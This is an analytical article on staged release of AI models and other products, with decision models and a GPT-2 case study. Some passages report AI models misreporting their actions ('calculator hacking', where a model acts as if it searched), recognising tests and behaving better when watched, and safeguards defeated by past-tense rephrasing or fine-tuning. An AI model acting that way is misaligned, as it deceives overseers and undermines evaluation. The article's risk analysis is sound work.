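# Staged release when the effect of each step is uncertain

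## What a staged release is and why the effect of a step is hard to know

A staged release makes something available, or lifts restrictions on it, in a sequence of steps with a period of observation between them. Drug developers, health authorities, software companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all use this method for much the same reason. They cannot know beforehand how much harm a full release would do, and a small release gives part of the answer while risking less harm. The preamble to the European Union's Directive 2001/18/EC (2001), on genetically modified organisms, sets out a "step by step" approach, in which containment is reduced and the scale of release increased only if evaluation of the earlier steps supports going further.

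Parents do the same with food. The CDC's *When, What, and How to Introduce Solid Foods* recommends giving a baby one single-ingredient food at a time and waiting three to five days before the next. The Merck Manuals, a medical reference, explain that if parents introduce many new foods in a short time, they can hardly tell which one caused a reaction. Adding egg to the baby's diet is a *step*, a change in what is allowed. The days until the next new food are a *stage*, during which the rules stay fixed, and three days is the *holding period*, the minimum time before another step. How much egg the baby eats is the *exposure*; in a public release, this is how much use, or how many people, a stage puts in contact with the possible harm. Removing egg after a rash is a *rollback*, a return to an earlier, more restricted stage.

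The same CDC page warns that a baby who eats only rice cereal may take in too much arsenic. No parent will see that harm within five days, and any holding period reveals only the harms that appear before it ends.

What everyone wants to know is the *step effect*: the change in risk that a step causes, as distinct from changes that would have happened anyway. Let R(rules, t) stand for the rate of harm at time t under a given set of rules. The effect of a step at time t₂ is then R(new, t₂) − R(old, t₂). If the rules change for everyone at once, an observer sees only the first of these two terms, and has to make do with a comparison of before and after:

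R(new, t₂) − R(old, t₁) = [R(new, t₂) − R(old, t₂)] + [R(old, t₂) − R(old, t₁)]

The left side mixes the step effect with drift, which is whatever would have changed between t₁ and t₂ under the old rules.

Estimating the effect of tightening is the same problem as estimating the effect of easing. The old and new rules swap places, so the step effect should change sign, and drift still makes the comparison harder to interpret. But delay in easing withholds a benefit, while delay in tightening lets harm continue, so the same doubt is a reason to wait before easing and to act quickly when tightening. The two effects also stop being opposites when a step has lasting consequences, such as an infection that has already spread or a file that thousands of people have copied.

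### Four fields that release in stages

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments eased and tightened restrictions on whole populations. The United Kingdom's 2021 roadmap is one example. Governments could measure the harm itself at full scale, which the other fields mostly cannot do. They could track infections, hospital admissions and deaths across a country, as well as how millions of people changed their habits when the rules changed. But a national step affects everybody at once, so the comparison includes all of the drift.

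Researchers normally begin a first-in-human drug trial by giving a very low dose to a handful of volunteers, then raise the dose group by group. They know what each person received, can follow the drug's concentration in the blood, and can often compare the volunteers with others on a placebo. Researchers in other fields cannot measure each person's exposure as exactly or observe as directly how harm increases with it. But these trials are too small to reliably detect rare reactions. A reaction that affects one person in ten thousand has about a 0.5% chance of appearing among fifty volunteers.

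Software companies can make the cleanest comparison. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes a seven-day schedule in which an app update goes to 1% of users with automatic updates, then to 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Apple selects these users at random. On the fourth day, a developer can therefore compare crashes among the 10% who have the update with crashes among the 90% who do not, on the same day, so drift cancels out. The developer can pause the release for up to 30 days in total, but pausing does not return anyone to the old version. The comparison is also imperfect because anyone can download the update manually at any time, and people who do so are not a random sample.

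Developers of AI models can record their models' behaviour in great detail. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the requests and answers, and can run old requests through a new model before any outsider uses it. By contrast, nobody can rerun an epidemic under different rules. But the company's records rarely show the harm a model causes, which happens later and elsewhere.

### What is particular to AI models

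An AI model's *weights* are the numbers, set in training, that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can publish the weights for download, or keep them on its own servers and let people send requests through an app or a programming interface (API), which is called hosted access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one published with its data and code and no restrictions on use. The levels in between include access through a single app, access through an API, and permission to *fine-tune* the model, which means to train it further on one's own examples. Any move along this scale can be a step in a staged release.

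The two ends differ in whether the developer can roll back a release. With hosted access for selected customers, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a developer can update or withdraw every running copy with little disruption. Publishing weights is an *irreversible step* because the developer can no longer do this. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which hinders casual misusers, but motivated people will find a copy that someone else has stored.

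A developer may plan to take that step late, only for someone else to take it early. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access, and the weights leaked 12 days later, as Irene Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The time between stages is meant for monitoring and for research into harms, and Solaiman estimates that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages for the same purpose, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains.

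Competitors also limit what a staged release can achieve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag of advanced open-weight models behind the leading closed ones at only several months, and Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year. A company that spends six months easing access to a hosted model may reach its last stage at about the time a comparable model becomes free to download.

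*Safeguards* are measures that reduce the chance or severity of harm from a released model. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering requests and answers, and watching accounts for signs of abuse. Users of a hosted model can try to trick a filter but cannot switch it off, while anyone with published weights can run the model without it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards.

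Before release, developers rely heavily on *capability evaluations*, which test what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or helping a novice with a biological weapon. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, caution that these tests measure ability, not risk. Risk also depends on who gets the model, the safeguards around it and the defences a misuser would face, and a release step changes most of these.

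A model's first users are usually the developer's own staff, so internal use is also a stage. Ziosi and colleagues find that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case. The company gave some staff a model built for long tasks, saw failures that its pre-release evaluations had missed, and paused access. It then wrote new evaluations, added monitoring and restored limited access. Staff know the product and work under their employer's supervision, so an internal stage with few problems is weak evidence that public release will go well.

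### Why nobody knows the step effect beforehand

**Tests differ from real use.** *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of this gap. The OpenAI team took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then did the same with real traffic after release. Over three releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts gave the right direction of change 84% of the time. In the categories where the method could be compared with a conventional test of deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time and the conventional test 54%.

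Still, the worst prediction by Williams and colleagues was too low by a factor of about 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for the model GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test environment and the live product, which better engineering might remove.

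Models can also distinguish tests from real use. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as one or the other, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of conventional evaluation, but only 5.38% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Conventional tests can also understate ability. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators may allow a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have.

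**People adapt to the new rules.** Some people stay at home before a lockdown begins or remain cautious after it ends. Users of a new AI model discover what it does well and give it tasks that nobody gave the previous model. Misusers look for gaps in its safeguards, some of them trivial. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. Conversations with older models cannot contain these responses to a new one. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do, which is when a developer would most want a forecast.

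**Harm appears late.** The *detection lag* is the time between a step causing harm and that harm showing in the data. For a respiratory virus, the lag is days to weeks, because infected people take time to fall ill and longer to reach hospital. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI misuse. Someone who gets useful help from a model in March may act on it in October, and investigators may never connect the two. Reporting is also limited. Ziosi and colleagues describe the existing databases of AI incidents as voluntary and hard to combine.

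**Other things change at the same time.** This is the drift in the equation above. Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehaviour rates varied while a single model was in service with how much they changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between models, though the reverse was true among the categories with the largest swings. Part of the variation within deployments arose because OpenAI adjusted its models' standing instructions. For GPT-5.4, the naive forecast that nothing would change did about as well overall as the simulation, but the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by at least half.

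The effect of a step can be detected only if it is large enough to distinguish from the background. Smaller effects still matter because, as Bengio and colleagues observe about successive open-weight releases, increments that each look acceptable can together raise total risk substantially.

### What a stage can settle and what it cannot

Observation can show how often a filter fails. Suppose it misses 1% of harmful requests. After 10,000 such requests, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about 0.2 percentage points, and after a million it is about 0.02. Rare failures take far more observation to detect. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations; a sample of one million has roughly a 10% chance of containing it. A longer or larger stage would reduce this uncertainty too, but if the stage consists of real use, observing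 the failure means letting it happen.

A patient attacker who plans to misuse a model, and knows that wider access is coming, has good reason to behave well during the restricted stage, or to stay away, and to begin after full release. The logs will then look the same whether or not such a person exists. Because a quiet stage is equally likely in both cases, it should not change the estimated probability that there is such an attacker, however long the stage lasts.

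Analysts can still reason about the attacker, but they have to use assumptions in place of the measurements a stage would have provided. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer who either releases a model to everyone or gives it to defenders first, which leaves the attacker one generation behind. In this setup, welfare under public release depends more on the capability gap between generations than on the level of capability. The capability figures come from a panel of language models questioned as if they were experts, and the analysis redraws these figures 150 times for each new model to see whether the best strategy changes. This is a reasonable check on the assumptions, but it can't replace data on attackers.

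Developers can also try to bound the damage by attacking their own models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for testing open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and found that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Such a test covers only what an attacker with the testers' skill and budget could do. A better attacker could do more three years later, and nobody can recall the weights. Developers who are unsure about a filter therefore have a reason to watch for longer, but if they are unsure about the attacker, they have a reason to strengthen safeguards or not release the weights.

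### The order of decisions

Anyone planning a release first has to decide whether to stage it at all, since delay has drawbacks and some harms will stay hidden however long the wait. They then have to choose the size and order of the steps and who gets access first. Each step needs a *trigger*, a measured value, fixed in advance, at which restrictions ease or tighten. Governments in the pandemic used figures such as hospital admissions; AI developers use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards are needed. The length of a stage and the number of users in it depend on how rare the harm it is meant to catch is and how slowly it appears. The figures then have to be collected, and someone has to use them to decide whether to advance, hold or go back. Anthropic faced most of these choices in 2026 with its Mythos-class models.

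## Deciding whether to release in stages at all

A staged release delays some of the benefit and exposes some people to possible harm, so it is worth doing only if it is better than both releasing everything at once and releasing nothing. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1960s, mostly how central banks set interest rates and whether to build on wild land that can't be restored afterward.

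### How far to move when the effect is uncertain

In 1967 the economist William Brainard worked out how strongly a policymaker should act without knowing how much effect each unit of action will have. Take a health authority that is easing restrictions, in a country whose hospitals can cope with 10 more admissions a day. Each unit of easing adds *a* admissions on average. The true number may differ from that average, and *s* is its standard deviation, roughly the typical size of the difference. The authority wants to land as close as possible to a target *y*, here 10. Overshooting fills the hospitals and undershooting keeps people at home for nothing, so Brainard's policymaker minimises the expected square of the miss. For a dose of *x* units, this is

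(y − ax)² + s²x²

The left-hand term is the square of the average miss, which shrinks as the dose approaches y/a. The right-hand term is the uncertainty that the dose itself creates, which grows with the dose. Their sum is smallest at

x = a·y / (a² + s²)

With y = 10 and a = 1, an authority that knew the effect exactly would ease by 10 units. The best dose is 8 units if s = 0.5 and 5 units if s = 1. When s = 1, easing by 10 units has an expected squared miss of 100, the same as not easing at all. Easing by 5 units halves that to 50.

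Uncertainty about a step's effect matters only relative to the average effect. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) uses this ratio to summarise the trade-off. If the uncertainty (s) is twice the average effect (a), the best dose is a fifth of the full dose. A developer is roughly in that position if it has an average estimate of a step's harm but would not be surprised by harm three times as large.

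Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, derives Brainard's rule with an extra source of noise that the policymaker cannot influence, and this noise does not change the best step size. In this model, rises or falls in admissions that would have happened anyway add the same amount to the expected loss whether the authority eases by one unit or ten.

Brainard's rule supports small steps, but it is not by itself an argument for staging, because the policymaker in the model acts once and learns nothing. The health authority that eases by 5 units will, on average, fall 5 admissions short of its target. As the Bank of England explains, a policymaker who follows the rule has to act again in the next period on whatever gap remains, and economists call spreading out the action in this way "gradualism". A staged release has a further advantage if the first step reveals something about *a*,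 because the second step can then be closer to the right size.

The squared miss is also a poor measure of harm in many releases, because it counts ten admissions too many as being as bad as ten too few. If overfull hospitals are much worse than unnecessary restrictions, the best dose is even smaller.

The same formula applies to tightening. When s = 1, an authority that wants to prevent 10 admissions a day, but is unsure how well its restrictions work, would impose half the restrictions it thinks it needs. This conflicts with the view that doubt is a reason to tighten quickly. Later work found conditions under which tightening quickly is right.

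### When doubt is a reason to act more strongly

A problem may get worse if left alone, and the policymaker may not know how fast. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, showed that a central bank unsure about the persistence of inflation may do best to respond more strongly than if it were sure. In the same model, uncertainty about the other parameters made the best response weaker, as in Brainard's model. According to *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023), the finding that a stronger response can be best goes back to a simpler model by Craine in 1979, and several economists have confirmed it in more complex ones.

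An invented example shows why. Suppose daily admissions are 10 above target and each unit of restriction reliably removes one. Imposing x units creates a burden of x², and any remaining excess carries over to the next month, multiplied by a persistence factor that averages 1. The authority wants to minimise the burden plus the expected square of next month's excess. If it is sure of the factor, it minimises x² + (10 − x)² and imposes 5 units. If the factor has a standard deviation of 1, its average square is 1² + 1² = 2, so the authority minimises x² + 2(10 − x)² and imposes about 6.7 units. The uncertain factor multiplies whatever excess the authority leaves in place, so uncertainty is a reason to leave less.

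Uncertainty grows with the size of the action in Brainard's model and with the size of the problem left uncorrected in Söderström's. A single release can involve both. A developer may not know how much misuse wider access will cause, which favours a small step outwards. If users find a way around a filter, the developer may not know how fast they will share it, which favours a large step back.

Central bankers have misjudged the persistence of inflation in both directions, though in one case they may just have been lucky. In the late 1990s US Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan suspected that higher productivity would hold inflation down, and he persuaded colleagues to wait one more meeting before raising interest rates. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, recounts that inflation fell below 2% while the Federal Reserve raised rates only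 once. Waiting worked less well after the pandemic. In *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility*, Schnabel (2022), a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, admitted that most central bankers had underestimated the persistence of inflation for a year and a half. She endorsed the advice to assume that inflation will persist, because underestimating persistence does more harm than overestimating it.

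A strong early response also makes sense if the means of responding may run out. Central banks cannot cut interest rates far below zero, and Schnabel gives this limit as another case where Brainard's principle fails. Jefferson attributes part of the Federal Reserve's forceful response in 2008 to the knowledge that it might soon be unable to cut further. A developer that plans to publish a hosted model's weights next month has a similar reason to act on a doubtful warning now, while it can still restrict the model.

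Brainard knew of an exception, which the Bank of England also notes, that caution can be wrong if uncertain quantities move together. Suppose the size of the problem and the strength of the remedy are both unknown and have covariance *c*, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. The best dose becomes (a·y + c)/(a² + s²). If c is large and positive, the remedy tends to work best when the problem is worst, and a larger dose offsets some of the uncertainty instead of adding to it.

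All of these results need probabilities, and there may be no sensible way to assign them for a new kind of harm. *Robust control*, a method economists took from engineering, instead means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Jefferson says this family of approaches often leads to stronger action, but Barlevy disputes that this is a general feature. In Barlevy's version of the Brainard problem, the policymaker knows only the range in which the effect of one unit lies, and the best dose is the target divided by the midpoint of that range. With a target of 10, the best dose is about 6.7 units if the range is 0.5 to 2.5, and about 16.7 units if it is 0.1 to 1.1. Whether cautious or forceful action is right depends on whether the action is more likely to prove far too strong or far too weak.

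Barlevy's robust policymaker does nothing if the effect might have the wrong sign. A restriction on a hosted model could have the wrong sign if it sends misusers to a rival's unmonitored model. Lowering the bottom of the effect's range from 0.01 to −0.01, with the top still at 1.99, cuts the dose from 10 units to zero. Barlevy regards such jumps as a weakness of the method, along with its dependence on which scenarios the analyst includes. If a developer plans for the worst case, the argument is then mostly about which scenarios to include.

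### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision has a cost that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Their standard case is a tract of wild land. A planner can develop it now, or preserve it and still have the option to develop it later, but development can't be undone. The future benefits of both uses are uncertain, and the planner expects to know more by the next period.

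Write P for the future benefit of preserved land and D for that of developed land. A planner who must settle the matter today gets the larger of the two averages. One who waits can see how P and D turn out and then take the larger. The gain from waiting is

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where E stands for the average over all the possibilities. It is never negative, because choosing after the facts are in cannot do worse on average than choosing before. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the same expression gives the value of postponing an investment such as a factory. No dislike of risk is needed for the result. Waiting is worth something even to a planner who cares only about averages.

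Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, gave a partly hypothetical numerical example. Botanists had found a perennial wild relative of corn in Jalisco, Mexico, that might lead to a cheaper crop. Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation a 25% chance of any benefit, worth at most $6.82 billion, and development a 90% chance, worth at most $7 billion. On average, future development was worth $3.111 billion and future preservation only $0.763 billion, but the option value was still $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore leave the land alone unless building now, instead of next period, brings an immediate gain larger than $0.328 billion, whereas an analyst who ignored the chance to learn would build for any immediate gain.

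Fisher states the two conditions the argument depends on. Postponing has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and can still act on it. In a discussion of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD calls the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". A developer who holds back a model for six months without testing it gains no such information.

Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the planner learns the same amount whether or not anyone develops the land. This is reasonable for their example of wild corn, since botanists can study the plant while the land is undeveloped. It also holds for some of what an AI developer wants to know about a new model, because staff can attack the model in private and watch what people do with comparable models that are already public. But the developer can't learn how real users behave with the new model just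 by waiting, because it has to expose some of them to the model to find out.

The mathematics also has limits. Fisher and Hanemann prove that the prospect of learning favours less development now, but only for a choice between developing everything and developing nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* extends the result to more cases than economists had generally recognised, but finds that the effect disappears if people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Delay also has irreversible effects, since a patient who dies while regulators consider a drug does not benefit from its approval.

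### A pilot worked through

A *pilot* is a first stage with low exposure. An invented example shows when it is worth running. A developer believes that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous in a way that tests have not found. Full release is worth 100 if the model is safe and costs 2,000 if it is dangerous. The units do not matter, so long as they are the same throughout. Not releasing is worth zero. Releasing at once has an expected value of

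0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110

so the developer should prefer not to release at all.

Now suppose the developer can run a pilot with 5% of full exposure. The delay reduces the value of a safe model from 100 to 90. If the model is dangerous and the pilot reveals it, the developer withdraws the model and the loss is 5% of 2,000, or 100. If the pilot misses the danger, full release follows and the loss is 2,000. With *q* as the probability that the pilot catches a danger that exists, the expected value is

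0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × [100q + 2,000(1 − q)] = −119 + 190q

The pilot's value is above zero only if q, the share of dangers it catches, is greater than 119/190, or about 0.63. If the pilot catches 80% of dangers, its value is 33. If it catches only half, its value is −24, and the developer should keep the model in-house.

Staging beats the −110 from immediate release as soon as q passes 0.05. A developer who has already decided to release, and is only choosing whether to stage it, will therefore find even a very poor pilot attractive. The pilot has to be much better than that to make the release worthwhile at all.

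If false alarms in the pilot also lead the developer to withdraw one in ten safe models, the break-even value of q rises from 0.63 to 0.67.

The answer also changes with the initial probability of danger. Keeping the other numbers as they are, each choice is best in the following range:

| Chance that the pilot catches a danger | Release at once if the probability of danger is | Stage if it is | Do not release if it is |
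|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | below 1.7% | 1.7% to 5.9% | above 5.9% |
| 50% | below 1.0% | 1.0% to 7.9% | above 7.9% |
| 80% | below 0.7% | 0.7% to 15.8% | above 15.8% |
| 100% | below 0.5% | 0.5% to 47% | above 47% |

A better pilot mostly helps by letting a developer try out models that would otherwise be too risky to release. It makes less difference for models that are probably safe.

The weak point of any such calculation is q, because nobody can look it up and a developer eager to release has an incentive to guess high. One partial check is to hire people to misuse the model during the pilot without telling the monitoring team, and count how many attempts the team notices. This gives an upper estimate of q, since real misusers may be more careful than hired ones.

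### Published weights

The pilot in the example protects people because the developer can end it. Suppose instead that the developer sends the weights to the first 5% of users. If the model proves dangerous, these users still have it and can pass it on, so catching the danger no longer limits the loss to 100. If the loss is 2,000 either way, q drops out and the expected value is

0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −119

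The developer has delayed the release without gaining any protection, and would have done slightly better by publishing to everyone at once. Detection may still help if a warning lets others prepare, for instance by repairing software that the model can attack. But even a pilot certain to catch the danger would be worth running only if the warning cut the loss from 2,000 to below 810.

A developer can avoid this by hosting the model first and publishing the weights later. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the AI Act, lists this approach as an example of a safety measure. A developer might initially hold back the weights, limit API access to vetted users, and widen access as monitoring results come in.

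Hosting first restores the ability to withdraw, but the pilot then tests a different product from the one people will eventually download, because filters stay on and users know the developer may be watching. If half of the possible danger would appear only after somebody removed the safeguards, a hosted pilot that catches 90% of the rest catches 45% of the total. In the example, this is well below 0.63, and staging has an expected value of about −34. The developer can catch more of the danger by letting vetted testers fine-tune the model on its own servers, where it can still switch off altered copies.

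OpenAI took a different course in July 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed publication of its gpt-oss models for further safety tests because publication could not be reversed. When OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned these models, as mentioned earlier, it acted more like Arrow and Fisher's waiting planner than like a developer running a pilot, since it learned something without exposing the public. But the fine-tuning could not show how the public would use the models.

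In 2019 OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months. No release could be undone, but the early ones contained weaker models. Staging by size limits the harm from any one step if the smaller version is less dangerous, and observers can learn about the larger version from the smaller one only to the extent that both attract the same misuse.

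Before releasing a model, developers of open-weight models can look at what has gone wrong with other developers' hosted models of similar ability. Open-weight models tend to trail the leading closed models by some months, so the public has often been using comparable hosted models for a while. Like a hosted pilot, though, this evidence doesn't show what would happen without filters, because those models ran behind filters too.

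### Objections to staging

Many new models are only slightly better than the last one, and critics doubt that these need stages. The table partly supports them, since even a perfect pilot is not worth running if the probability of danger is below 0.5%. A developer with accurate tests before release and good monitoring afterwards would fall into that range more often. But it is hard to know that a jump is small. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems. A model with nearly the same test scores as the last one may also have new weaknesses in its safeguards, which a limited release could reveal. For a minor update to a well-understood model, a short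 stage or none seems right, but the developer should have to explain why it thinks the update is minor.

Delay also withholds benefits, sometimes from people who badly need them. In the example, this is a loss of 10 out of 100. If the delay instead destroyed half the value of a safe model, the pilot would have to catch about 82% of dangers to be worth running, rather than 63%. A larger loss therefore makes a weak pilot harder to justify, but a good one is still worth running. Delay is harder to justify when the model would protect people. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them, and each week of delay leaves those defenders exposed to attackers with other tools. Giving defenders early access reduces this harm, but someone has to choose who gets it, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing drew attention to those left out.

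Developers under commercial pressure often argue that rivals will release anyway, but this strengthens the case for release only if a rival's model would replace more of the harm than of the benefit. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival will soon publish an equivalent model, whatever the developer decides. Half of the expected harm is then beyond the developer's control, but the rival's model would also supply half of the expected benefit, so every payoff in the example halves and the break-even value of q stays at 0.63. Harm might be easier to replace than benefit if misusers would switch to the rival's model at once and ordinary customers would not. If only the harms are halved, the break-even value falls to 0.2. Immediate release still has an expected value of −10, while a pilot that catches half of all dangers is worth about 29. Rivals therefore weaken the case for withholding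 a model much more than the case for staging its release. Some developers have written clauses about competitors into their safety policies, which creates the further risk that each will use the others' haste to justify its own.

A quiet pilot can give false comfort, and this seems to me the most serious of the objections in practice.

Before the pilot, the developer put the probability of danger at 10%. If the pilot had an 80% chance of catching a danger (q = 0.8) and finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%. If it had only a 30% chance, the probability falls to about 7%, and full release still has an expected value of about −61. The developer sees the same result in both cases. To avoid reading too much into it, a developer can write down an estimate of q, and the reasons for it, before the pilot begins. That estimate should be close to zero for attackers who can wait until the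 pilot ends, and low for rare harms if the pilot has few users.

Very small steps do little harm but may teach almost nothing. Economists have studied this conflict between caution and experimentation. Wieland (1998), in *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, modelled a central bank that can learn about the economy from the results of its own decisions. Even with learning, the best policy was usually more cautious than one that ignored the uncertainty, with exceptions when uncertainty was very high and inflation was close to its target. Svensson (2003), in *Optimal Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, places Wieland's policy between Brainard's and the one that ignores uncertainty. In the health authority's case with s = 1, this would mean easing by between 5 and 10 units. But Svensson also lists a model by Ellison and Valla in which the prospect of learning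 calls for even smaller moves than Brainard's, so the theory does not settle how much bolder an experimenter should be.

In the pilot example, raising exposure from 5% to 20% increases the loss when the danger is caught from 100 to 400, and the break-even value of q from 0.63 to 0.74. For the same delay, the larger pilot is better only if it is at least 1.19 times as likely as the smaller one to catch the danger.

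## Choosing the steps and their order

A developer can raise exposure from 5% to 20%, or keep the number of users fixed and change who they are, what the model will do for them, or how strict its filters are. These steps carry different risks and teach the developer different things.

### Ways to divide a release

For AI, the idea of a scale of release comes largely from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, in which Irene Solaiman sorted releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. One of these levels is gradual or staged release. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar range. Outsiders can study a more open model more thoroughly, but its developer has less control over the risks. Solaiman treats *gating*, or selecting who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access, though gating is unreliable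 for downloads.

Staged release doesn't fit well on this scale because it is a way of moving between the other levels. A single scale is also too simple now that developers can divide a release in at least seven ways.

The number of users is the easiest thing to vary between steps. If a company picks the first 1% of users at random, they resemble the other 99%, so the company can use their experience to predict everyone else's. Common failures show up quickly, but a lone dangerous user among a million has only a 1% chance of being in the first group.

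A company can instead choose early users by type, such as hospitals and security firms. It then learns what experts can do with the model and where the filters hinder their work, but little about misuse, because it has picked people it trusts. Early users may also report less if the company can revoke their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral third party decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing theirs.

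The steps can also differ in model size, as they did with GPT-2. The effects of releasing a small version are a poor guide to the effects of releasing larger ones if the larger ones can do new things.

Developers can also switch on abilities one by one. A model might at first only write text, then browse the web, then run code, then work unattended for hours. If complaints about unwanted purchases begin in the week after browsing starts, browsing is probably the cause.

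A fifth way to stage a release is to start with strict safeguards and loosen them later. The developer soon learns where the filters block legitimate work, because the people affected complain. It is harder to learn how much harm the blocked requests would have done, and the developer needs to estimate that before loosening any safeguard.

Staging by region is useful to health authorities, who can ease restrictions in one region and compare it with its neighbours. It is less useful for releasing a model that can attack software, because a user in New Zealand can attack a hospital in Norway, outside the region the developer is monitoring.

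Finally, staff can use a model before customers do. For example, the news report *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) states that Google engineers who used the new model submitted over 35% more code through AI agents and had to reverse nearly a third fewer changes. Such figures measure how useful and reliable a model is, but they don't measure misuse.

### What to change first

If each of these seven dimensions had just two settings, restricted and open, there would be 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. A developer who opened one dimension at a time would pass through only eight of them, including the starting point.

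Some harms occur only when two restrictions have both been lifted. Suppose a model is dangerous only if the public can use it and it can run code. The developer can open the model to the public first and add code execution later, or let vetted users run code first and admit the public later. In either order, the harm appears only at the last step, because no earlier stage combines public access with code execution. The last step should therefore be small, however well the earlier ones went. For instance, the developer could start by letting 1% of the public run code.

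The order still affects how much the developer learns during the release. Evidence from one stage applies best to the next when the two differ in only one respect. Irreversible steps belong at the end. If the developer will open the model to the public regardless of what vetted testers report, releasing it to them first can give them a head start but does not serve as a test.

These aims can conflict. Security professionals often have the most to gain from early access, and they may need a model without filters to do their work, which makes them very different from the general public.

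### GPT-2, released in four sizes

GPT-2 writes text by continuing a passage the user gives it. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI had made the model in four sizes, measured in *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

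In May OpenAI also published samples of text from all four versions, so outsiders could start building detectors for the largest model six months before they could download it. Publishing samples early is an easy way to give defenders more time.

Four institutions studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell University examined whether readers believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how detectable the model's text was after fine-tuning. Negotiating with these partners took a long time. OpenAI later suggested vetting partners once and giving them several models on the same terms. It also noted that each additional partner made a leak more likely.

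At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had three versions of GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article, picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts, and asked people to judge them. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real newspaper. Kreps and McCain then repeated the study without picking the best stories by hand, since a mass producer of spam would not do so. The gap between the two largest versions was smaller than the gap between the 355-million and 774-million versions, and the largest version mainly improved the best stories, not the average one. This was useful evidence that the last step seemed to add less than the one before, although the surveys measured whether people believed the stories, not whether the stories would cause harm.

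OpenAI tested a simple detector on an equal mix of human and GPT-2 text. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. A better detector, made by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the largest. Detectors trained on a large version's text also worked on smaller versions, but those trained on a small version's text did worse on larger ones. A website that prepared using only the early, smaller releases would therefore have been less able to detect text from the last one.

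Text from the early releases also became harder to detect after the models were out. During 2019 researchers developed nucleus sampling, a new method of choosing each next word. OpenAI's detector was least accurate on text generated this way, and anyone could use the method with a version of GPT-2 they had already downloaded.

**Misuse.** OpenAI watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage. This talk had declined by mid-May. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found no clear cases of them sharing malicious code. It acknowledged that it could not observe states or sophisticated criminals this way.

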